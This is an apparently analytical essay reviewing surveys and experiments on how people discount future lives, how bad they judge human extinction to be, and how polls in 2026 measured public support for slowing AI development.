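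If so, most people who liked the equal split preferred favouring their grandchildren to favouring themselves. In both versions, though, the most popular policy was the middle one for the respondent's own generation, which would do better under one alternative and worse under the other. Some people may instead have chosen it as a safe compromise, which would explain why support for it barely changed when its contents did.

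Graham and colleagues also asked about disastrous floods that would damage homes and infrastructure, instead of about lives. In this version, 29% of people chose the policy that most helped their own generation when an equal split was available, and 32% did when it was not. People may feel less obliged to protect their grandchildren's buildings than their grandchildren's lives. The interviews also took place during and after exceptional flooding in Britain, which may have made people think of present victims. The researchers point out that it could equally have made people more worried about later floods.

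The wording matters too. Cropper's respondents were asked about anonymous people at a given date, whereas Graham's were asked about "your children's generation". This may explain why having children seemed to have opposite effects. In the American surveys, people with children under 18 at home discounted lives saved 25 or more years away more heavily, perhaps to protect their children while they were young. In Britain, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely to choose the life-saving policy that favoured their own generation. A parent may think of the small child she has today when she reads "25 years from now", but the phrase "your grandchildren's generation" may make her think of that child's children.

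### Why people count later lives for less

*Pure time preference* means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, not because it is uncertain or goes to richer people. A survey that finds a high discount rate may therefore not have found any pure time preference. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes giving less weight to a later outcome because it does less good from giving less weight to the good itself. Only the second is pure time preference. He also separates the weight we give our own future from the weight we give other people's, since someone who neglects her pension may still care a great deal about her grandchildren.

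#### Uncertainty and progress

A respondent might count every life equally, whenever it is saved, but think that a programme promising to save people in 100 years has only a 30% chance of working. Even if it works, she thinks there is only a 10% chance that those people would otherwise have died, because medical advances would probably have saved them anyway. She therefore expects a programme that promises to save 100 lives to save three, and will want about 33 future lives promised for each present one. Cropper's formula would give her a discount rate of 3.5% a year, though her pure time preference is zero.

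Respondents' explanations suggest that such reasoning was common. Among respondents in the Washington area who always chose the present programme over one 25 or 50 years away, 31% said that technological progress would make it possible to save people later, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference. Cropper and Portney's 1992 article for Resources for the Future reports that in the Maryland survey, which also asked about a 100-year delay, about a third cited progress and another third thought today's problems more pressing. People who expected progress may have been rejecting the question's premise that the later programme would save people who would otherwise die. Respondents who expect AI to cure most diseases would have even more reason to reject it.

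*Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports an experiment on public policy in which people discounted delayed benefits, largely because they were uncertain about them. There was little evidence of impatience. People doubted that the policy would have its intended effect over a long period and that later politicians would stick to it. Both doubts apply to AI, since a voter may care about people in 2126 and still expect a safety law passed now to be useless or repealed long before then.

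#### Expected wealth

Economists often discount later money because people will probably be richer by then, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. This argument works less well for lives, since dying is no less bad for someone with a higher income. If expected wealth were the main reason for discounting, people should discount money much more heavily than lives. In Cropper's national survey, the rates over five years were similar, at 20% for money and 17% for lives, and people who discounted one heavily tended to discount the other heavily too. They may favor the present in general, or they may answer any "now or later" question in much the same way. Asking about money first also raised the discount rate for lives, which gives the second explanation some support.

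Wealth could still matter indirectly, because richer descendants may be able to pay to save themselves. A respondent who believes this may see future deaths as someone else's responsibility, even if she values future lives as much as present ones.

#### Self-interest and social distance

In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) tested whether people's support for a policy drops sharply once its benefits fall after their own deaths, as it should if they discount later lives because they want to save themselves. In the study, 2,405 people in the UK each made eight choices between pairs of policies that varied in cost, policy area, number of lives saved and delay before the benefits arrived. For one group, the delay ranged from 10 to 100 years. People preferred earlier benefits, but their support declined at a fairly steady pace as the delay grew, with no special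 drop at the end of their lives.

Another group in the same experiment read only whether the benefits would arrive within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it. Parents chose these three kinds of policy 59%, 50% and 43% of the time, and non-parents 57%, 49% and 41%, according to the supplement to *Policy Discounting Across and Beyond the Lifespan*. Cropper's national survey also provides evidence against simple selfishness. The 40% of respondents who said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families were not significantly more likely to choose the present-day programme.

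Barnfield found that the number of lives mattered much more than the delay, and that people preferred larger benefits later to smaller ones sooner. This seems to contradict the 47% of Cropper's respondents who chose to save 100 lives now over 7,000 later. One reason may be that Barnfield's respondents saw several numbers in succession, which tends to make people pay more attention to quantity. Another may be that none of his policies saved anyone immediately, whereas choosing the later lives in Cropper's survey meant letting 100 people die that year.

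*Social distance*, the lack of closeness we feel towards strangers, may explain part of the steady decline. Gustav Agneman, a behavioural economist quoted in Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024), compares sacrificing for people in the distant future to sacrificing for people who live far away. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) add that people centuries from now are hypothetical as well as strangers, so we are unsure how best to help them.

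*Moral Future-Thinking*, which reports five studies with 1,652 people, offers some evidence that social distance plays a role. People felt less obligation towards those further in the future, and the decline was steeper for socially close people than for socially distant ones. We would expect this if people feel extra concern for those close to them and that extra concern fades with time, since they feel less of it for strangers even today.

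#### Feeling less about later pain

The psychologists Coleman and DeSteno came closer to isolating pure time preference. They asked more than 1,000 people to consider somebody who breaks an ankle or suffers from respiratory problems, either now or 25 years from now, according to Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet*. People accepted that the later pain would be just as bad but cared less about it. The scenario stated the injury as a fact, so doubts about whether a programme would work can't explain the difference.

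Measuring how much concern people feel for future victims doesn't tell us what they would endorse on reflection. Someone who feels less for a later victim might still reject a policy that favours present victims only because of that feeling. Or she might decide that the feeling is right, because we owe more to people who share our time. It is not obvious whether we should call her feeling or her considered judgement the preference.

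### Concern over centuries

Newer surveys ask about much longer periods. In a study that its researchers describe in The Conversation (2026), one group of US adults gave their own views about future generations and another guessed the average American's views, with 1,000 people across the two groups. *Future Generations*, by brainlenses, reports that people extended moral concern to an average of 28 generations, or about 700 years. They thought society should consider 17 generations when making decisions, and lawmakers 16. The guesses about other Americans were lower, at 21 generations for moral concern and 13 for both society and lawmakers.

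The gap between the two groups suggests that Americans underestimate one another's concern. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) proposes that correcting this mistake might encourage collective action. The average of 28 is harder to interpret. According to Good Good Good's *New study*, people saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and indicated how many belonged inside their "moral circle". Nobody could go beyond 50, and the length of the list may have suggested what answer was reasonable. The public could also be sharply divided, since the average would be 28 if 45% of people included all 50 generations and the rest stopped at ten.

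Respondents also give up nothing by including people in a moral circle. Someone can include the people of 2700 and still give each of them a thousandth of the weight she gives her neighbour. At Cropper's 3.8% discount rate, people 700 years away would have almost no weight, yet a respondent could apply that rate and still include them without contradicting herself. The drop from 28 generations to 17 when the question turned to society's decisions hints that people become more selective when something might depend on their answer.

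*Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* found across 15 studies that people expressed less moral concern for future generations than for marginalised groups of living people, and even than for some non-human groups. Someone could include 28 generations in their moral circle and still rank them all below these groups.

The concern people report for future generations also shifts easily. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, tested short exercises, such as prompting people to think about the long-term consequences of their actions. In an article about the research, Syropoulos (2025) reports that the exercises led people to include more future generations in their moral concern, in three online studies with over 8,700 participants. The effect appeared even when giving more concern to one group left less for others. If a few minutes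 of reflection can change how many generations people include, many of them probably had no fixed limit in mind beforehand.

All these questions assume that there will be future people to save or care about. A respondent who gives future people full weight hasn't said whether it would be a loss if they were never born.

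## How bad people think human extinction would be

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, devised a comparison that separates the deaths in a catastrophe from the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. He considered three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared peace, the death of 99% of people, and the death of everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which step is larger. He expected most people to say the step from peace to 99% dead, according to *Derek Parfit*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). Parfit himself thought the step from 99% to 100% was larger, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a long and good future.

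A respondent's answer depends on more than how much she values future people. Suppose a catastrophe kills 80% of 8 billion people. As before, let w be the weight she gives each later person and F the number who would live later if nothing went wrong. Let r be the share of that future she expects to remain after 80% have died. In her view:

harm of killing 80% = 6.4 billion + w × (1 − r) × F

further harm of killing everyone else = 1.6 billion + w × r × F

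The further harm is larger when

w × (2r − 1) × F > 4.8 billion

If she expects ten trillion later people and a full recovery, so that r is 1, she needs to give each of them only about one two-thousandth of the weight of a living person to agree with Parfit. But if she thinks the survivors would save half of the future or less, she would disagree with him however much weight she gave future people, because at least half of the future is already lost when 80% die.

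### Five versions of the question

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of the comparison to the public in a set of studies with 2,507 people. They first checked whether people think extinction is bad, and 78% of 183 Americans said it was. On seven-point scales with a midpoint of 4, the average was 6.0 for how strongly extinction needs to be prevented and 5.4 for whether reducing the risk deserves funding more than areas such as education and health care.

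For the comparison itself, they replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the deaths open, and lowered 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Each participant read one of five versions:

- The *plain* version described no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone.
- The *zebra* version described the same three outcomes for the world's zebras.
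- In the *sterilisation* version, the catastrophes left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but killed nobody.
- The *reminder* version added a request to consider the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died.
- In the *good future* version, humanity would live for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", either straight away or after recovering from the catastrophe.

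Schubert and colleagues call extinction *uniquely bad* in a person's view if she judges the step from 80% to 100% to be larger than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. These are the shares who did:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebra | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
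| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. The percentages leave out people who didn't rank the three outcomes in the expected order, who made up 17% of Britons and 34% of Oxford students in the plain version. These exclusions don't explain the pattern, because as a share of all the Britons who read each version, the figures would still rise from 19% for the plain one to 39% for the reminder and 67% for the good future.

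Schubert and colleagues attribute the low figures in the plain version partly to sympathy for the victims, which draws attention to the immediate deaths. They expected people to feel less sympathy when the victims were zebras, or when people were sterilised and nobody died. The British results fit this explanation, but the American increase in the sterilisation version could be due to chance. Sympathy for the dying can't explain why about half of Britons and most Americans still thought sterilising the first 80% was the larger step. These respondents may have been counting the living people who would lose the chance to have children, and so still comparing harms to people alive now.

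### An unstable judgement or a missing belief

The share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad more than tripled between the plain version and the good future version. People may have no settled judgement and answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Or their values may stay the same, and they may learn something from the longer versions that they didn't know or hadn't assumed about what extinction would destroy.

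Some of the evidence suggests that a missing belief explains people's answers. In the preliminary study, people who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. The people devoted to reducing extinction risk presumably already had a long and good future in mind, and reading a description of one made no significant difference to their answers. However, there were only 65 of them across the two versions, and the researchers had selected them for ranking this cause above all others. Under the formula, someone who doubted that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people would also have good reason to change her answer after reading that it would recover.

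The effect of the reminder is harder to explain this way. Everyone already knows that humanity has no future if everyone dies, so people could only have learned that it might recover from the smaller catastrophe. The researchers also put "the long-term consequences" in bold, which drew people's attention to them and perhaps hinted that the researchers thought they mattered. Emphasizing the immediate effects instead, such as having to bury 6.4 billion people, might have pushed the answers the other way.

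In the good future version, humanity would recover, last for a very long time and be very happy, while extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Because this version changed several things at once, the gap between it and the reminder doesn't show how much the quality of the future matters by itself.

Schubert and colleagues suspect that more people would find extinction uniquely bad if they thought carefully. In both public samples, people who did better on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were more likely to hold this view. This is weak evidence that reflection leads people to it, because those who do well on such tests may differ in other ways, such as how well they handle proportions.

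A few further measurements would help to separate the explanations:

| What a researcher could do | Result if a belief was missing | Result if answers follow the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what people expect about recovery and the future, before and after the prompt | Mostly people whose expectations changed give a new answer | People give new answers without changing their expectations |
| Describe the deaths vividly but add no facts | Few answers change | Many people now find the first 80% of deaths the larger step |
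| Describe a long but miserable future | Fewer people find extinction uniquely bad than in the plain version | More people do, because the text still draws attention to the future |
| Ask the plain question again a month later | People who still believe what they read keep their new answer | People return to the usual answer even if they still believe it |

The miserable future would be especially informative because the two explanations predict changes in opposite directions. I suspect both are partly right, but we would need these results to check.

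Coleman and colleagues have since tested whether new reasoning changes a related judgement, the priority people give to preventing extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) did not repeat Parfit's comparison but found similar basic views. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of people called extinction within the next 100 years bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither.

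In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, an exercise meant to show them how much more was at stake in extinction. The exercise lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it did not significantly change how people prioritized extinction risk against health care, education and other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.54 without the exercise and 0.64 with it. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a harm by its size did not change these priorities either.

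Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The group without the exercise in the first experiment favoured extinction risk, while the untrained group in the second favoured current issues, averaging −0.68. This 1.2-point difference is about twelve times the effect of the city exercise. Question order may have contributed, because only people in the second experiment estimated the chance of extinction before setting their priorities.

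Answers also conflicted within a single sample. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But 71% said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate of it to justify that priority. At least a third of the sample therefore gave both answers. Many people also seem willing to call extinction risk the top priority only when they aren't comparing it with other issues. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

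### Whether people value creating happy lives

Parfit's view of extinction depends on the idea that it is good when happy people come into existence. Narveson denied this in his slogan about "making happy people", and philosophers have often assumed that most people share his intuition. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Population ethical intuitions*.

In one study, 157 Americans imagined adding one person to a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale where 4 meant that the addition left the world equally good and 7 that it made the world much better, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08. On average, then, participants thought an extra happy life improved the world about as much as an extra miserable life worsened it. A second study, in which people added someone to an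 empty world or to one with 10 billion inhabitants, gave a similarly symmetrical result, though the ratings were more extreme for the empty world. Fewer than 2% of participants said that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. People read about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought it mattered both that the child's life might be full of happiness and that it might be full of suffering, while 15% thought only the possible suffering mattered.

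These results count against the claim that most people are neutral about happy lives, but they don't show that people would value a future with trillions of people. In another study, Caviola and colleagues described pairs of happy civilisations that would last for millions of years, with one ten times as large as the other. They told participants that neither would suffer from overcrowding or run short of resources. People preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, with an average of 5.12 on a scale where 4 meant no preference. The average fell to 4.33 for 10 million against 1 million, and to 3.71 for 10 billion against 1 billion, a slight preference for the smaller civilisation. The median ideal size was 1.5 million. Some participants mentioned overcrowding anyway, so they may not have fully accepted the description.

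Multiplying w by F misdescribes the view of people who value a happy civilisation but care little about its size, though they may still care how long it lasts. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a long history with few people alive at a time, such as 1 million for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one. Coleman and colleagues take this as a sign that people value humanity's continuation for its own sake, beyond the happiness it would contain.

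The answers also vary with the task. Participants weighed suffering more heavily when they judged a whole population instead of one extra person. Even after accepting that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, they said on average that 62% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, though the most common answer was 51%. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, has only weak confidence in the finding about adding happy people because he expects such judgements to depend on which populations people can choose between. The difference between the tasks somewhat supports his objection.

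### If AI is the cause

Most of these studies left the cause of extinction open or mentioned AI as one of several examples. According to the Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, the institute began a project in May 2025 and plans to run nationally representative surveys and experiments on how Americans view extinction and the catastrophes that might lead to it.

To apply Parfit's comparison to AI, researchers would have to specify what happens after humans go extinct. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay written for effective altruists, argues that AI systems might drive humans extinct and then continue civilisation themselves. If those systems had lives of value, the future would not be empty, as it would be after an asteroid killed all complex life. A critic replied that AI systems would probably not care about the things humans care about, so the future would be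 worse by human standards. Researchers could test how much this matters to the public by telling some respondents that happy AI systems would survive, others that unfeeling machines would, and others that nothing would.

How bad people think extinction would be affects how much risk they should be willing to accept. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. In one of its models, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligent AI and would have 1,400 if its launch succeeded. On those figures alone, launching immediately gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching, unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 97%. Delay can still be better if it makes success more likely, and the paper's fuller models often favour a short pause. But someone who also cares whether humanity continues has a further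 reason for caution, which this calculation leaves out.

### What saving and giving reveal

People can say in a survey that they care about humanity's survival without giving anything up, so some people look at behaviour instead and conclude that this concern is sincere but weak. They argue that if we cared deeply about humanity's distant future, we would save much of our income for later generations or give it to causes that protect them. Most people spend their money on themselves and their children, and leave or give away fairly little beyond that. Birth rates have also fallen across much of the world, and political debate is mostly about people alive today.

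People who spend little on preventing extinction may still care about it, because one person can hardly affect whether humanity survives. If our ancestors had saved half their income for us, we might be richer, but we would probably be no safer from extinction. Imagine that Hana would gladly give up $1,000 to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Her own donation of $1,000 would lower it by perhaps one in a trillion, so she keeps the money. But if a referendum proposed that every household pay $1,000 for a programme that would lower the risk by a full point, she would vote yes.

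Coleman and colleagues found that the public shares the reply's main premise. On a seven-point scale, people rated governments' ability to reduce extinction risk at 5.8 and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

Low saving is ambiguous for another reason. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how people divide spending between now and later when they might die and humanity might also go extinct. Having children can partly offset the effect of a person's own mortality, because her descendants may benefit from what she leaves. Extinction would leave no descendants, so a higher risk of it always makes people in the model more impatient. Someone might therefore save little because she thinks extinction is a real danger.

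Ben, the hypothetical respondent, gives full weight to each of ten trillion future people. If Hana's $1,000 donation lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, he would expect it to save ten lives, which is an excellent bargain. People's private behaviour therefore implies that few of them both count lives as Ben does and believe that their money would have even this tiny effect. That behaviour is still consistent with more moderate concern about extinction.

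Voting is a better guide to what people want governments to do, but a single vote almost never decides a referendum, so people can vote for a noble cause without expecting their vote to make them give anything up. People's record of acting through governments is also mixed. Voters have often put cheap energy ahead of cutting emissions, although few of them expect climate change to end humanity, and each country can hope that others will make the cuts.

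Survey questions about collective priorities also suggest limited concern. In one survey, people ranked extinction risk sixth of eight issues. In Jain's poll, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction left AI out of their top two issues. This is evidence against the view that strong concern appears as soon as the question turns to politics, but it isn't conclusive. A voter may leave AI off her list because she sees no difference between the candidates on it or doubts that any law would work.

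A more direct test would ask the same people to donate privately to a programme and to vote on a compulsory tax of the same amount to fund it. If many who refused to donate voted for the tax, believing that the result would count, their refusal would be weak evidence that they cared little about extinction. If they also rejected the tax, researchers would still need to find out whether they cared little about extinction or doubted that the programme would prevent it.

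## Public estimates of AI risk and support for slowing AI

A voter may reject a tax to prevent extinction because she thinks extinction is too unlikely to justify the money. A pollster would have to ask her for a probability to find out, but the probabilities people give depend heavily on the format of the question. In the largest known example, one group's median estimates differed by a factor of 600,000 between question formats.

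### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same sample to fill in the blank in "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

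If a government valued a statistical life at $10 million, removing the risk from AI would be worth $200,000 per person at a 2% risk, but only 33 cents at 1 in 30 million. For 340 million Americans, the totals would be $68 trillion and about $113 million, without counting anyone unborn. The $68 trillion total is unrealistic, since most people could never pay $200,000. Even so, a government that believed the 2% estimate would fund almost any safety programme that worked, while one that believed the lower estimate would reject most large programmes.

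Since 2% and 1 in 50 are the same number, the two formats should have produced the same answers. The surveys can't show why they didn't, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. It asked two of four possible versions:

| | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 30 million |

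The percentage format may have pushed answers up. Someone who thinks AI could conceivably kill everyone, but almost certainly won't, may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest whole numbers above zero. The examples may have pushed answers down by suggesting that extinction belongs with lightning deaths and future presidents. Some people may also have misread the second format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may focus on the larger number and think the rarer event is more likely. A respondent who made this mistake would have written a large X to express a large risk.

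The medians don't show how many people changed their answers. If nearly half the group had written zero the first time and the rest had written 2% or more, a few changed answers could have moved the median a lot.

Neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million should be taken as the public's real estimate of the risk. But the median for AI relative to the median for all causes was similar in both surveys, at 40% in the first and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a rough idea of how much of the danger comes from AI, but no settled idea of how large the danger is.

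An institute staff member, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The institute then listed better ways to elicit low probabilities among its research plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Later evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format. For example, the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk chose from ranges of probabilities, with a median answer of 40% to 60%, while AI researchers who typed a number in reply to a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions the ranges as one possible reason for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, a change in the wording and two years of progress in AI.

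A researcher could fill the two empty cells in the table, or avoid numbers by asking whether AI is more likely to cause human extinction by 2100 than lightning is to kill a given person during their life. Anyone who believes the 2% figure should say yes, and anyone who believes 1 in 30 million should say no.

### Four polls in one month

Pollsters mostly ask about concern or policy rather than numerical probabilities. Several did so in September 2026, shortly after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone.

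Politico's pollster, Public First, offered people two options, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four. CBS News distinguished between slowing AI development and stopping it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), which asked about the speed of AI development without proposing a policy. The Los Angeles Times reported the 64% figure from that survey.

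| Poll | Date in September | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks; or continue, for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News | 16–18 | Options that included slowing down and stopping | Most would slow down, very few would stop |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | Too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
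| Quinnipiac University Poll | published on the 30th | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Depending on the poll, the share of Americans who wanted to halt AI development that month was 48%, 30% or very small. These differences could reflect the answer options rather than public confusion. Politico gave no option to slow down, so people who wanted that had to choose between a pause and continuing, or say they didn't know. If the 30% who would stop development had all chosen Politico's pause, the other 18 percentage points or so must have come from the 47% who would slow it down. The rest of that 47% could have chosen to continue or been among the 22% who, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), did not know.

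The options also differ in how long development would halt. A pause is temporary, and "until their safety can be evaluated" sets a condition for restarting, whereas stopping altogether sounds permanent. Politico's options also included reasons, which makes them harder to interpret. Someone who wants a pause but thinks today's AI is nowhere near good enough has to endorse a statement she disagrees with.

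People can support competing policies when they judge each one separately. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least a third supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may just have been expressing general caution.

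Much of this caution is compatible with wanting AI to exist. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

The questions about danger differ just as much. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans said advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. In Jain's poll a few months earlier, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sensibly call the risk moderate, be very concerned about it and still say extinction is unlikely. That person would count as worried in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls but not in Jain's.

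The verbal answers give a little information about the numbers. The middle respondent in Politico's poll called the risk moderate, an unusual description of a 1 in 30 million chance. But Politico polled adults in general and set no deadline, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the period up to 2100 and had published its results by 2023, so the comparison can't establish that 2% was the more accurate figure.

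### A trend or a month of alarming news

Polls taken during a wave of warnings might reflect only brief alarm. The best check is a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and during September. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Most of the rise in pessimism had therefore happened by the spring, and the September warnings did not noticeably add to it.

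The Pew Research Center (2025) has an older series on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited:

| Date | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (different wording) | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose sharply in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, then stayed level for two years. Quinnipiac's figures suggest it rose again after that, though they measure views about harm in daily life rather than general concern.

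The Annenberg Public Policy Center also questioned 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years barely changed, from 42% to 39%, while opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The surveys could evidently detect a real shift in opinion, so the small change on the broader question suggests that those views were stable over this period.

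Individual answers were only moderately stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. Some of that instability may have been error rather than real change.

None of these repeated questions mentions extinction, so anyone looking for a trend in fears of extinction has to compare different questions, and the result depends on which ones they choose. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). Comparing that with Politico's 63% for at least a moderate risk suggests almost no change. But The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that 54% told Quinnipiac the same month that AI would threaten humanity, while 31% thought it would help. Compared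 with Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026, that looks like a rise of 19 points. However, the 2023 question made people choose between threat and help, while the 2026 question let them say they were somewhat concerned about a possibility.

Reason reports that almost 70% of people in an April 2023 YouGov poll endorsed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, compared with 48% support for a pause in Politico's 2026 poll. The gap is more likely to come from the questions than from a fall in support, since people have grown more worried about AI. YouGov asked about a short, partial pause, while Politico reminded people of the benefits they would miss.

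The September news can't explain the general unease about AI, which predates it, but it may well have raised the figures on extinction. These polls don't show by how much. Politico could find out by asking its question again in a quieter month.

### What the questions leave out

None of the questions described above mentions future generations, and a respondent can fear extinction entirely on her own account.

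Some questions do mention a downside to prioritizing safety, though a vague one. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In a survey a year earlier, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). But 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. For them, slower development is an added benefit, so their support doesn't show what they would give up for safety.

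Falling behind other countries is a more convincing drawback of slowing AI. Politico asked about it when it extended its poll to Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the countries found it acceptable for their own country to fall behind if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. But Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if keeping up meant taking risks. The same voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40% when the question didn't mention other countries.

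Even here, the poll didn't say how far behind a country would fall or what its people would lose. A pollster could learn more by naming a specific loss, such as a delay to a particular kind of medicine or a drop in income, and varying its size between groups. The pollster could also tell half the respondents that the policy would protect people alive today and the other half that it would protect people born after 2100. If support were the same in both halves, respondents might value present and future people equally, or they might be reacting to the words "AI" and "protect" without paying attention to who benefits.

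### Safety against innovation

People reveal more of their priorities when safety competes with something else they want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a choice experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey took place in December 2025, well before the September warnings, and the results came out in July 2026.

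Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, were written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The differences for the other two features were about a quarter as large.

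The 12 points understate how often people preferred safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so a choice between them couldn't favour either one. Let p be the share who chose the safety proposal when the purposes did differ. Then, roughly,

0.57 × (2p − 1) = 0.12

which makes p about 61%. Random mistakes also shrink a majority like this. But even if people were as erratic as those in Jenke and King's repeated questions, correcting for it would raise the figure only to about 64%.

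In Quinnipiac's survey, support for safety standards that slow AI development outnumbered opposition by more than nine to one. In the study that made innovation a rival goal, the ratio in favor of safety was closer to three to two. The two studies covered different policies and countries, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect this drop if most people like both safety and innovation. The ratings support this reading, since even proposals with the less popular features, including those meant to strengthen innovation, scored above the midpoint of the scale.

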